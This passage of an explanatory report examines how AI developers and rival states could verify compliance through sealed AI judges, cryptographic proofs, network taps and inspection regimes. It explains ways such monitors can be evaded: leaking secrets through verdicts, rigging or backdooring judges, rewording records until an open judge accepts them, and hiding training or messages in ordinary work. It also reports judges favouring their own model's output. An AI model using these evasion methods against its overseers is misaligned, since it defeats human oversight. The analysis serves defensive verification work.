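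Spot checks can be proved in milliseconds, while full proofs take minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the company commits to every intermediate number in a run. The checker picks one number at the output, confirms that it follows from the numbers that feed into it, then picks one of those and works back to the input. This should reveal that a company had used a very different model, but it protects less well against subtler cheating and exposes the numbers that it checks.

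| Method | What the parties must trust | What it can handle | Cost compared with an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Capable Model Environment | The model's competence and fairness, and whatever seals and resets it | Questions of judgement about messy evidence from several parties | About the same, plus the cost of sealing |
| Trusted execution environment | The chip's design and manufacturer, and the code inside | Any program that fits, with secrets from several parties | About 2 times on the same type of processor (Schnabl and colleagues) |
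| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that implements it | An exactly defined calculation on one party's secrets | 41 to 50 times without full secrecy (Solberg); 500,000 times in the 2025 estimate (Baker and colleagues) |

The most practical design today is an AI judge inside a trusted execution environment, since it can weigh messy evidence from both companies with modest overhead. A company that does not trust the chip could also ask for a proof.

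### AI negotiators and ARIA's programme

AI agents could also use sealed environments to negotiate. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) considers an inventor who has to describe an idea to sell it but fears that the buyer will steal it. In the paper's model, each side sends an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, which deletes the conversation if the agents do not reach a deal. The inventor's agent can then safely reveal everything. Limits on what the agents may spend or accept reduce the damage from their mistakes.

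This works only if the agents believe the environment is safe. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested ten AI models as inventors' agents in 2,000 simulated conversations. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the invention it gave away.

| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in a trusted execution environment | 0.30 |
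| It was in one | 0.45 |
| It was in one, and the attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| It was in one, but the attestation check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed check. A passed check should have been the best evidence of safety, but it hardly changed how much the models revealed on average, and three of them revealed less. The models also trusted an unsupported claim too readily. None of them was in a sealed environment and the attestations were fake, so the experiment tested only how models respond to such evidence. An AI judge avoids the problem of misjudging an attestation because it does not have to decide what to reveal, and the companies and their engineers check the attestation instead.

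The experiment's funder, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is spending nearly £50 million on a programme to help AI agents deal securely with strangers. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes the programme's main test, an "Arena" in which agents will run small businesses that trade, make payments and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run the best business, and others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. The Arena is due to open in early 2027.

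ARIA is also paying for open-source tools and basic research. The programme's founding document, *Scaling Trust* (2026), includes among its goals "verifiable forgetting", meaning proof that someone who received sensitive data has deleted it. It recommends sealed chips for low-stakes uses today and cryptography where the stakes justify the cost. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an early project in which AI agents negotiated contracts and turned them into blockchain programs that enforce the terms automatically. None of this work is specifically about monitoring AI developers, but the Arena's attackers may find flaws that would also affect a sealed judge.

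### How secrets can still get out

A sealed chip can leak secrets through side channels, physical clues such as its response time or power use. If the judge in the compliance case spent an extra minute on every suspicious run, OpenAI could estimate the number of such runs from the delay. Releasing every verdict at a fixed time would solve that problem, but other clues are harder to hide. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported that researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's sealing and attestation technology in 2024.

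Attestation also depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer. If the manufacturer kept a copy of the chip's secret key, it could sign a false statement that the agreed judge was running. This matters most when the manufacturer is, or is controlled by, one of the parties, as Chinese officials might suspect of an American chipmaker. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips and compare the layers with the published design, though this would be slow and expensive. Rival states might instead guard a small data centre together.

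Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from different manufacturers. This makes the verdict more reliable but the secrets less safe. Suppose each of two chips has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. Both would have to be compromised to agree on a false verdict, and the chance of that is only 0.25%. But either one could leak the data, and the chance that at least one is compromised is almost 10%.

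Some of the cryptography may also need replacing. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in algorithms that protect the internet, though neither named the algorithms (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*).

Even a perfectly sealed judge reveals something through its verdicts. If OpenAI could change the limit that the judge checks Anthropic's figure against and ask again, it could find the exact figure by repeatedly halving the range. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one number from a million. The companies should fix the limit and the number of questions in advance.

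Someone who had tampered with the judge could also use its verdicts to leak secrets in code. One yes-or-no verdict a week can carry at most 52 bits a year, which is far too little to steal a model but enough for a short password.

Allowing only a few answers protects the secrets, but a company found "over limit" gets no explanation and cannot easily argue that the judge was wrong. A paragraph of reasons would help, but it could carry hundreds of times as much secret information as the verdict. Baker and colleagues suggest letting tests reveal more when a finding is ambiguous, if the company under inspection cooperates. In the compliance case, the judge could show its reasons to Anthropic alone, since the secrets are already Anthropic's. But if OpenAI had supplied confidential questions, the reasons might reveal them to Anthropic.

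## Checking the AI judge for bias and tampering

Attestation proves which model gave the verdict, but not that the model is fair. OpenAI could confirm that the agreed judge had read Anthropic's records and still suspect that the judge is lenient towards text from Anthropic's models, or that someone trained it to overlook certain violations.

A slightly lenient judge could change the verdict in a close case. If Anthropic had 110 unapproved training runs against its limit of 100, a judge that wrongly accepted ten of them would return "within limit", despite judging 99.5% of the 2,000 runs correctly.

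### Judges that favour their own family

Most measurements of this bias come from a simpler task, in which AI models compare or grade answers to ordinary questions. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families, shown in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers.

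Awuni and colleagues tested whether AI judges favour their own model family by comparing how often different judges preferred the same family's answers. The Yi judge preferred Yi's answers 49.7% of the time, counting ties as half, while the other three judges did so 42.1% of the time. All four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A simpler check is whether a judge prefers its own family's answers to everyone else's, but those answers may just be better. In this study, that check mostly measured quality, and it made the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge almost neutral.

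Judges may prefer text from their own model family partly because it is more familiar. Each word of that text was about twice as predictable to them as words in other text, and accounting for this shrank the estimated preference by 61%, although this is only a correlation. The result is a bad sign for developers that build monitors from their own models, because those monitors mostly read text from the same model family.

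The order of the answers mattered even more. When the two answers swapped places, the judges changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. The Gemma judge changed its choice in 78.8% of pairs, which is consistent with picking the first answer about 88% of the time.

Clear criteria do not remove a judge's bias toward its own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, which can be checked by running them. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. The ratio was still between 7 and 15 among cases of similar difficulty, so subtler mistakes in GPT-5's code are unlikely to fully explain the gap. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, at 97%,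 which shows that a judge can be accurate overall and still treat models very unequally. On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model gave itself almost 11.

### Judges that don't

Some models favour their own answers when judging, while others mark them down. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two outside models had rated as equally good. It measured how often each judge chose its own answer regardless of which was shown first, then subtracted the rate at which the judge did the same for an arbitrary third model's answer. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time,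 against a baseline of 42%. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed no clear bias either way. *UDA* (2025) also found both kinds of judge. On one benchmark, judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 38% below to 90% above other judges' ratings.

Some of an AI judge's apparent favouritism towards its own answers is due to incompetence. A model that cannot solve a problem may miss an error in its own answer, but it may also miss the same error in anyone else's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this, and only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant.

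OpenAI therefore cannot assume that a judge made by Anthropic would favour Anthropic. It has to test that particular judge for bias, preferably on the kind of records the judge will read.

### Countries and languages

A judge between rival states might also favor one country. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on seven disputes between the United States and China, including Taiwan and trade. Some models agree with almost any statement, so the study also reversed each question to cancel out that tendency. On a scale from -2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American), the five Chinese models averaged -0.75 and the five American ones +0.12. The gap between the two groups was 1.50 on Taiwan but only 0.38 on trade.

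Language affected the answers about as much as the developer's country did. All 11 models, including the American ones, gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.84 points. Switching to Portuguese moved the answers by only 0.12 points. If American records are mostly in English and Chinese records mostly in Mandarin, a judge could treat the two countries differently even if its developer were from a neutral country.

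In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) looked for the source of the bias by comparing seven small open models before and after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to respond to users. The models read about incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and chose which had acted more justifiably. In six of the seven, post-training moved the answers towards the developer's home region, with Western models shifting away from China and Chinese models towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The other Chinese models ended near neutral or slightly against China. With only seven developers, the overall pattern is weak evidence (p = 0.032 on one test and 0.125 on another).

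These are questions of opinion. An AI judge has less room for bias when it checks a fact, such as whether a manager read a plan, but none of these studies measured national bias in compliance verdicts.

### What reduced the bias

Telling a model to be fair only partly reduces its bias. An instruction to answer neutrally cut Qwen's lean towards China by 36% to 56%, depending on how the question was worded. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh et al., 2025) found that simple instructions had a limited effect on models' preference for particular countries' accounts of history.

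Changing the judge's task can also reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This cut self-preference by 31.5% on average in the models with a strong bias. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

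Hiding the parties' names from the judge is an easy precaution, but replacing them with invented names may not prevent bias. Qwen favoured a fictional country called Zhaodong and marked down one called Bretherland. Randomly labelling the parties "Party A" and "Party B" would reveal less about them.

The parties can also test for bias by giving the judge the same records twice with the names swapped, and again in translation. If the judge's software always gives the same answer to the same input, any change in the verdict must come from the names or the translation. If 300 swaps produce no change, the parties can be 95% confident that swapping would change the verdict in fewer than 1% of similar files. That is good evidence against accidental bias, but a saboteur would make sure that the judge passed this test.

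### Flaws that testing cannot find

In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a flaw in it that ordinary testing cannot find.

If Anthropic supplied the judge for its own inspection, OpenAI could therefore test it for months, find nothing and still not know whether it would wrongly clear Anthropic in the real inspection. The sealed-judge design of Shumailov and colleagues assumes that someone has already vetted the model for hidden flaws, but the theorem undermines that step. Examining the model's internal workings doesn't yet solve the problem either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) concluded that such methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts would universally accept.

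The theorem means that a judge's origin matters: who chose the training data, who ran the training and who had the file before the parties recorded its fingerprint. Attestation can prove only that nobody has changed the judge since then. The theorem does not show that anyone has tampered with a real judge.

### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem with their instruments. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe the detector that told the two apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads.

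Confirming that a container holds a real warhead is harder, because a detailed radiation measurement can reveal the warhead's design. The host needs to know that the instrument will not record or transmit the measurement, and the inspector needs to know that nobody has rigged it to approve an empty container. Each side therefore worries if the other supplies the instrument.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this in the Trilateral Initiative. They developed equipment with an information barrier, which kept the full measurement inside a sealed box and let inspectors see only a green or red light. The lights showed whether the plutonium met a few agreed criteria, such as being weapons-grade or exceeding a set amount. Inspectors could test the equipment beforehand on samples whose contents everyone knew. The initiative ended before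 anyone had used the equipment in real inspections.

Britain and Norway took the idea further from 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons and Britain may not share its designs, so they developed an information barrier together, using simple, cheap parts that both sides' engineers could understand. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser at Princeton later built a similar device around a 1970s processor, reasoning that nobody at the time would have rigged it for warhead inspections.

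The British and Norwegian approach also used random choice among identical instruments. The host will not let an instrument leave after it has measured a warhead, so the inspector can never take that one apart. But the inspector can pick one at random for the measurement and take others home to dismantle. Suppose there are ten instruments, and the inspector uses one and dismantles three. The host's best strategy is to rig two, which gives it only a 13% chance that the inspector uses a rigged instrument and dismantles only unrigged ones. The inspector has a 53% chance of dismantling a rigged one.

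Surveillance flights raised a similar issue. Under the Open Skies Treaty, a country could inspect a foreign observation aircraft before it took off, or insist on supplying the aircraft itself, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

### Building a judge together

Joint design carries over to AI fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic could agree on the training data, generate the random starting values together and each keep a full record. Either could then rerun parts of the training to confirm that the other had not swapped in a different model. One company could still slip harmful examples into the shared data, so both would have to review all of it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that rivals might plant backdoors in anything they build together, but they still consider verification methods one of the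 better areas for cooperation.

Training a capable model from scratch is expensive. A cheaper option is to start from a third party's open model and do only the post-training jointly. If Bladon and Bent are right about where national bias comes from, joint post-training might remove much of it. It would not reliably remove a flaw the original developer had hidden.

Simplicity is much harder to achieve, because nobody can trace billions of parameters the way an engineer can trace every connection in a 1970s processor. But the parties can give the model less to do. For example, they could ask a small model whether the manager had commented on the plan before signing, rather than whether the run had genuine human approval. Ordinary code would handle the rest, and people could check a sample of the model's answers by hand. For the hardware, Baker and colleagues call for openly published chip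 designs that many experts have vetted.

Random choice works for the chips but not for copies of a model, because every copy has the same flaw. The lottery has to choose between different models. Each company could nominate five judges, and a joint lottery could pick one after Anthropic had committed to its records. But if Anthropic had rigged all five of its nominees, it would still have a 50% chance of getting one of them. Using one judge from each side would be safer.

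### One judge from each side

Suppose two judges each catch 90% of violations and raise a false alarm in 5% of clean cases, and that their errors are independent. If one judge's flag is enough, the pair misses a violation only when both judges miss it, so it catches 99% of violations (1 - 0.1²). But it also raises a false alarm whenever either judge does, which happens in 9.75% of clean cases (1 - 0.95²). If both judges must flag a case, the pair catches 81% of violations (0.9²) and raises false alarms in only 0.25% of clean cases (0.05²).

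AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. At that correlation, n judges are equivalent to about n/(1 + 0.39(n - 1)) independent ones. Two judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, nine to 2.2, and no number of judges to more than 2.6.

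The same correlation raises the chance that both judges miss a violation from 1% (0.1 × 0.1) to 4.5% (0.01 + 0.39 × 0.1 × 0.9). The last two columns of the table apply the Bayesian model of belief to an audience that trusts both judges to be honest.

| Rule | Violations caught | False alarms | A clean verdict multiplies the odds of compliance by | An accusation multiplies the odds of a violation by |
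|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 5% | 9.5 | 18 |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 99% | 9.75% | 90 | 10 |
| Either may flag, shared errors | 95.5% | 7.9% | 20 | 12 |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 81% | 0.25% | 5.3 | 324 |
| Both must flag, shared errors | 84.5% | 2.1% | 6.3 | 40 |

Shared errors most weaken the verdict that each rule is meant to make convincing. When two judges could each have objected and neither did, shared errors reduce the clean verdict's force as evidence by more than three-quarters. They reduce the force of a joint accusation by almost nine-tenths. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

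Choosing judges from rival companies does not guarantee that their errors are independent. In Kohli's tests, the two judges with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Those tests covered models from 2024 and 2025 on a language task, so the parties would need to measure the correlation for their own judges and records. They could then choose a pair that tends to make different mistakes, even if neither judge is the most accurate available.

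Tampering is worse than shared error because it gives one side control. If Anthropic and OpenAI each supply a judge and both judges must flag a violation, Anthropic can block every accusation by rigging its own judge to answer "clean". If one flag is enough, OpenAI can rig its judge to accuse Anthropic whenever it likes. Adding a third judge that neither company built, and taking a majority vote, prevents any single rigged judge from deciding the outcome alone. If each honest judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of clean cases, and their errors are independent, three honest judges together catch 97% of violations and wrongly flag 0.7% of clean cases. If one judge always answers "clean", the other two must agree, so the rates fall to 81% and 0.25%. If one always accuses, a flag from either of the others completes the majority, so the rates rise to 99% and 9.75%.

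### Open or secret parameters

The parties also have to decide whether to publish the judge's parameters, or weights. There is a strong case for publishing them. A fingerprint means little to a company that has never been able to examine the model, and Shumailov and colleagues note that full attestation in a trusted execution environment requires an open model in practice. Outside researchers could also look for bias, as they did with Qwen and Gemma, and either side could rerun a disputed verdict.

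The drawback is that Anthropic, as the monitored company, could use its own copy of the judge to privately reword a damaging record until the judge accepted it. If the judge catches 90% of rewordings and Anthropic tries 50, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one gets through, assuming the attempts are independent. Without a copy, Anthropic would have to submit a rewording untested, with a 10% chance of success. Weekly commitments would help somewhat, since Anthropic would have to doctor its messages as it went along and more employees would know.

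If a judge's parameters are secret, the inspected party has to trust whoever holds them. If OpenAI trained such a judge to inspect Anthropic, Anthropic could not practise fooling it, but would have reason to fear that it was biased towards accusing Anthropic. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that an open model inside a sealed environment could be used to certify a private one. Such a check could find ordinary defects, but probably not a well-hidden flaw.

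Delayed disclosure, as with retired test questions, would have some of the benefits of both. OpenAI would commit to its secret judge before the first inspection and release the parameters a year later, when it replaced the judge with a newly trained one. Anthropic could then run the retired judge on its old records with the names swapped, and show everyone any verdicts that changed. The replacement would have to be different enough that practising on the old judge did not help much with the new one, and Kohli's results suggest that this is hard to achieve even with models from different companies.

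## Verification between rival states

A company that wants to deceive a monitor usually also has to deceive its own government, and some of its employees may leave for a competitor. A state faces fewer obstacles. It can spend billions of dollars on a hidden data centre, order chip factories to misreport their output, jail anyone who talks and use its intelligence services to tamper with the monitor's equipment. It may also have more to gain, because it could gain a military lead over a rival that keeps a promise to slow down. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argued that a pact could work without trust if each country were confident enough that the other faced the same limits.

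Spying can give a state some confidence that its rival is complying. Satellites show new data centres and the power lines that supply them, but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or running an existing one for customers. The state under inspection therefore has to help prove its own compliance.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), looked for ways rival states could verify AI agreements under four pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could spread a training run over many small data centres at little cost, and that better algorithms could quickly increase what a given number of chips can do. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover that work.

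### A scheme for data centres

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model above a certain size without running agreed safety tests. American checks on a Chinese data centre could work as follows, and China would check American data centres in the same way:

1. Inspectors from both countries examine the hardware and fit recording devices to the network. They then monitor the building continuously, so that nobody can add an unrecorded cable.
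2. The devices take a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves each group of chips, including the code. The United States receives the fingerprints, and China keeps the data.
3. China declares what each group of chips was doing, such as training a particular model.
4. The two countries draw some time periods at random. China sends the data for those periods, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard.
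5. Computers there recalculate the fingerprints to confirm that the data are genuine, then repeat the declared work. They can also run tests whose content the United States has kept secret.
6. The neutral data centre reveals only whether the work matched China's declaration and complied with the agreement.

Harack and colleagues proposed the recording devices, the fingerprints and the neutral data centre. Checking only a random sample of periods, as in the replay of developers' logs, reduces the computing needed. Three months contain 12,960 ten-minute periods. If China's declarations were false for 2% of them, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false declaration 99.8% of the time. Rerunning 300 periods takes 2.3% of the original computing, so a neutral data centre with about 1,200 similar chips could keep up with a Chinese one that had 50,000.

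The devices have one narrow job, which makes them easier to trust than an AI chip. They don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could make them together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues thought they might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. Adding new verification features to AI chips would take several years and might need the help of Nvidia and its Chinese competitor Huawei. Inspectors also can't check the whole structure of a leading chip without destroying it.

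Devices outside the chip could also work with chips from either country, which matters more as the two supply chains separate. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Some leading chips can already produce the fingerprints themselves, using the same technology as a trusted execution environment. Harack and colleagues suggest running the chip and network device systems in parallel, so that a cheater would have to defeat both.

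The neutral data centre would hold some of both countries' most valuable secrets, and the host country could seize it if the agreement collapsed. Delaying the checks would make the secrets less sensitive. If China handed over its data six months late, a thief would get an older model, but a violation could continue for six months before anyone noticed.

### Hiding training inside ordinary work

A cheat could also do all the declared work and use spare capacity for forbidden work. Suppose it declares that its data centre of 100,000 chips only answers customers' questions, but the answers use only 90% of the computing. Every answer would still match in the neutral data centre's checks, while the equivalent of 10,000 chips trained a forbidden model. The chips training the model would have to exchange their progress. The network devices should record those exchanges, but the cheat might hide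 small messages in the wording of the answers.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out what it would take to rule this out with today's algorithms. At least one of these three conditions would have to hold:

- Tests account for more than 95% of the chips' computing, so that little is left for training.
- Operators wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a training run cannot build on its earlier progress.
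- Recalculating the answers reduces the capacity for hidden messages to below 0.01%.

The author knew of no prototype that had met any of these conditions, so the estimate of several months looks optimistic, at least for a system that could resist a determined state.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification, three technical and three that depend on people. They designed the layers for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so the layers would not apply to smaller users.

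| Layer | How it could expose a violation | Main weakness | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips record traces of their own activity | A state may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips | Open, heavily vetted designs that leading chipmakers adopt |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips | Software that can confirm that the chips did only the declared work |
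| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether the declared work explains all the computing | Unsolved technical problems | Good estimates of the power each task should use, and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Little preparation |
| Staff interviews | Answers contradict each other or the records | Accomplices may lie successfully | Little preparation |
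| National intelligence | Agencies find evidence through informants, hacking or intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Little, since states already do this |

A complete version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so the others would still work if one failed. The Bayesian model of belief shows how much this redundancy helps when every layer is mediocre. If each layer independently catches half of all violations and raises a false alarm in 5% of compliant cases, a clean result from one layer multiplies the odds of compliance by 1.9. Clean results from all six multiply them by 47, from five by 25 and from four by 13. A government that starts at 50% confidence and requires 95% needs a multiplier of 19, so it could still reach 95% after losing one layer, but not after losing two.

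More layers also mean more false alarms. With these figures, an honest country would set off at least one alarm in 26% of inspections. The agreement would need a way to investigate an alarm before anyone treated it as proof of cheating.

The layers are also not completely independent. All three technical layers rely on secure computers to analyse their data, so a state that compromised those computers might defeat all three at once. The three layers that depend on people would then multiply the odds by only 6.9, raising the government's confidence from 50% to 87%.

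Whistleblowers are most useful against large conspiracies. If 500 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 99%. If only 20 people know, the chance is 18%. This layer of verification could weaken as AI agents do more of the research, because a state would need fewer human accomplices.

Baker and colleagues also worry that verification could do harm by exposing secrets, slowing innovation or concentrating power. If a monitoring device could also shut chips down, for example, whoever controlled it could disable a rival's AI industry. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

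### What governments could verify now

Harack and colleagues judged that countries could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. Subject to political limits, countries could also verify agreements to share chips or knowledge about AI risks. They could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Limits on AI weapons would be hard to verify even then, because the weapons move around and armies keep the details secret.

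Baker and colleagues similarly concluded that the layers of verification that depend on people could give some assurance soon, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve the remaining problems.

Work in 2026 has improved some of the components. Proofs of an AI model's replies, such as Solberg's, now take little enough computation for a state to check small pieces of work without sending data to a neutral facility. They still take too much computation for large training runs, and they do not help to find undeclared data centres.

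Political demand has also grown. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP has since recommended that countries with national AI institutes develop verification technology together.

For now, governments mostly rely on companies to describe their own systems. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that recent rules in the European Union, the United States and China include self-reporting, but warns that it cannot replace outside checks.

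### National inspectors or an international staff

The rival states could inspect each other themselves. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. They checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and stayed until 2001. Soviet inspectors did the same outside a factory in Utah.

Inspectors of this kind, like party agents at a polling station, mainly reassure the side that sent them. Washington could readily believe a clean report from its own inspectors at Votkinsk, but other countries had no inspectors there and might have doubted an American accusation. The host also has good reason to suspect that a rival's inspectors are spies.

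The other model is an international staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) employ inspectors from many countries and report to their member states. Findings from such an agency can persuade a country like Brazil, which would have no inspectors of its own in China or the United States. But in an AI inspectorate, the United States might worry about the Chinese inspectors, and China about the American ones. If the agency excluded both nationalities, it would lose many of the people who know most about advanced AI.

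An international agency can also give states a reason to join. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that the OPCW and IAEA support their members' peaceful use of chemistry and nuclear energy. An AI agency could similarly offer safe applications to countries that agree to inspections.

China already admits international nuclear inspectors. According to *Local detours on a narrow path*, the IAEA works there alongside two Chinese bodies within ministries led by the Communist Party. The essay describes truly independent regulators as unrealistic in China, but competence, transparency and oversight as achievable. However, China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, so the IAEA is not there to find a hidden weapons programme, which limits the precedent.

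The two approaches could be combined. American and Chinese inspectors would guard the neutral data centre and check its equipment, since each government will want its own people there. An international staff could watch the results come out and report them to everyone else, which would make it harder for either government to invent a violation or for the two to hide one together.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

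Official talks have not yet covered inspections. American and Chinese teams discussed AI in September during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed an AI Dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents among the results. None of the eight items mentions checking whether either country keeps its promises.

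In November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). That would be useful preparation, since two countries need to agree on how to run a safety test before they can agree on its result.

The incident channel relies on self-reporting, so silence could mean either that nothing has happened or that officials are hiding something. Public statements do not specify who will staff it or what will happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Still, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says that such a channel does not require the two sides to trust each other first (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI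 safety*, 2026). It could help in the early hours of a crisis, when each government is trying to work out whether the other meant to cause it.

When Xi and President Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This rule is close to the kind that Harack and colleagues considered hardest to verify. A foreign government that detects a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer weighed the AI's advice or just followed it.

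China's official position is that it and the United States should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi told Trump this, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. That concern is reasonable for verified limits, because a cap on training that began while American models were ahead could preserve the American lead. China would also be opening its data centres to a country that refuses to sell it the best chips.

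Some Chinese scholars also dislike how much American AI safety depends on AI companies. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong described Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model as a claim to the moral high ground that exposed a deeper problem in American governance.

American officials fear theft and cheating. In September, three US government agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs, and said the Chinese government probably knew. Beijing called the accusation "groundless". If the agencies are right, a neutral data centre would contain the American models those companies want. Bessent said keeping the lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Trump opposed global rules at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

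The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommended a more modest start: the two countries would share information about emerging threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities. Neither would have to let inspectors in, but each would still have to decide who would represent it in these exchanges.

### Finding a Chinese counterpart

American evaluators have no obvious Chinese equivalent. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that the ability to test models and the power to act on the results often belong to different people.

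The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is an emerging network of technical experts without clear authority over developers. The Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the security services and several other Chinese bodies all have some claim to authority over AI safety. Asia Society concluded that Beijing still had no clearly empowered evaluator for the most advanced models.

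The United States has a similar problem. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience testing advanced models than any other part of the government, and five leading companies let it evaluate theirs, but it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. Chinese officials could fairly ask whether CAISI would be free to report that an American company had broken an agreement.

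A workable counterpart might therefore combine two bodies. CnAISDA's experts could run the tests, and the Cyberspace Administration could order Chinese companies to cooperate. The US government would have little reason to believe a favourable report from a body that could not publish an unfavourable one, so it would still want American inspectors to see the evidence.

The choice of officials also affects whether talks last. The United States and China held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not survive the change of American president. Asia Society said this was mainly because the dialogue relied on diplomats and White House staff without technical expertise or authority over advanced models. It suggested that biological and nuclear risks might be a practical starting point, since neither government wants AI to help other countries or terrorists build biological or nuclear weapons.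 The American nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, but the tests are classified, so it could share only part of what it learned.

### Hidden sites and shrinking training runs

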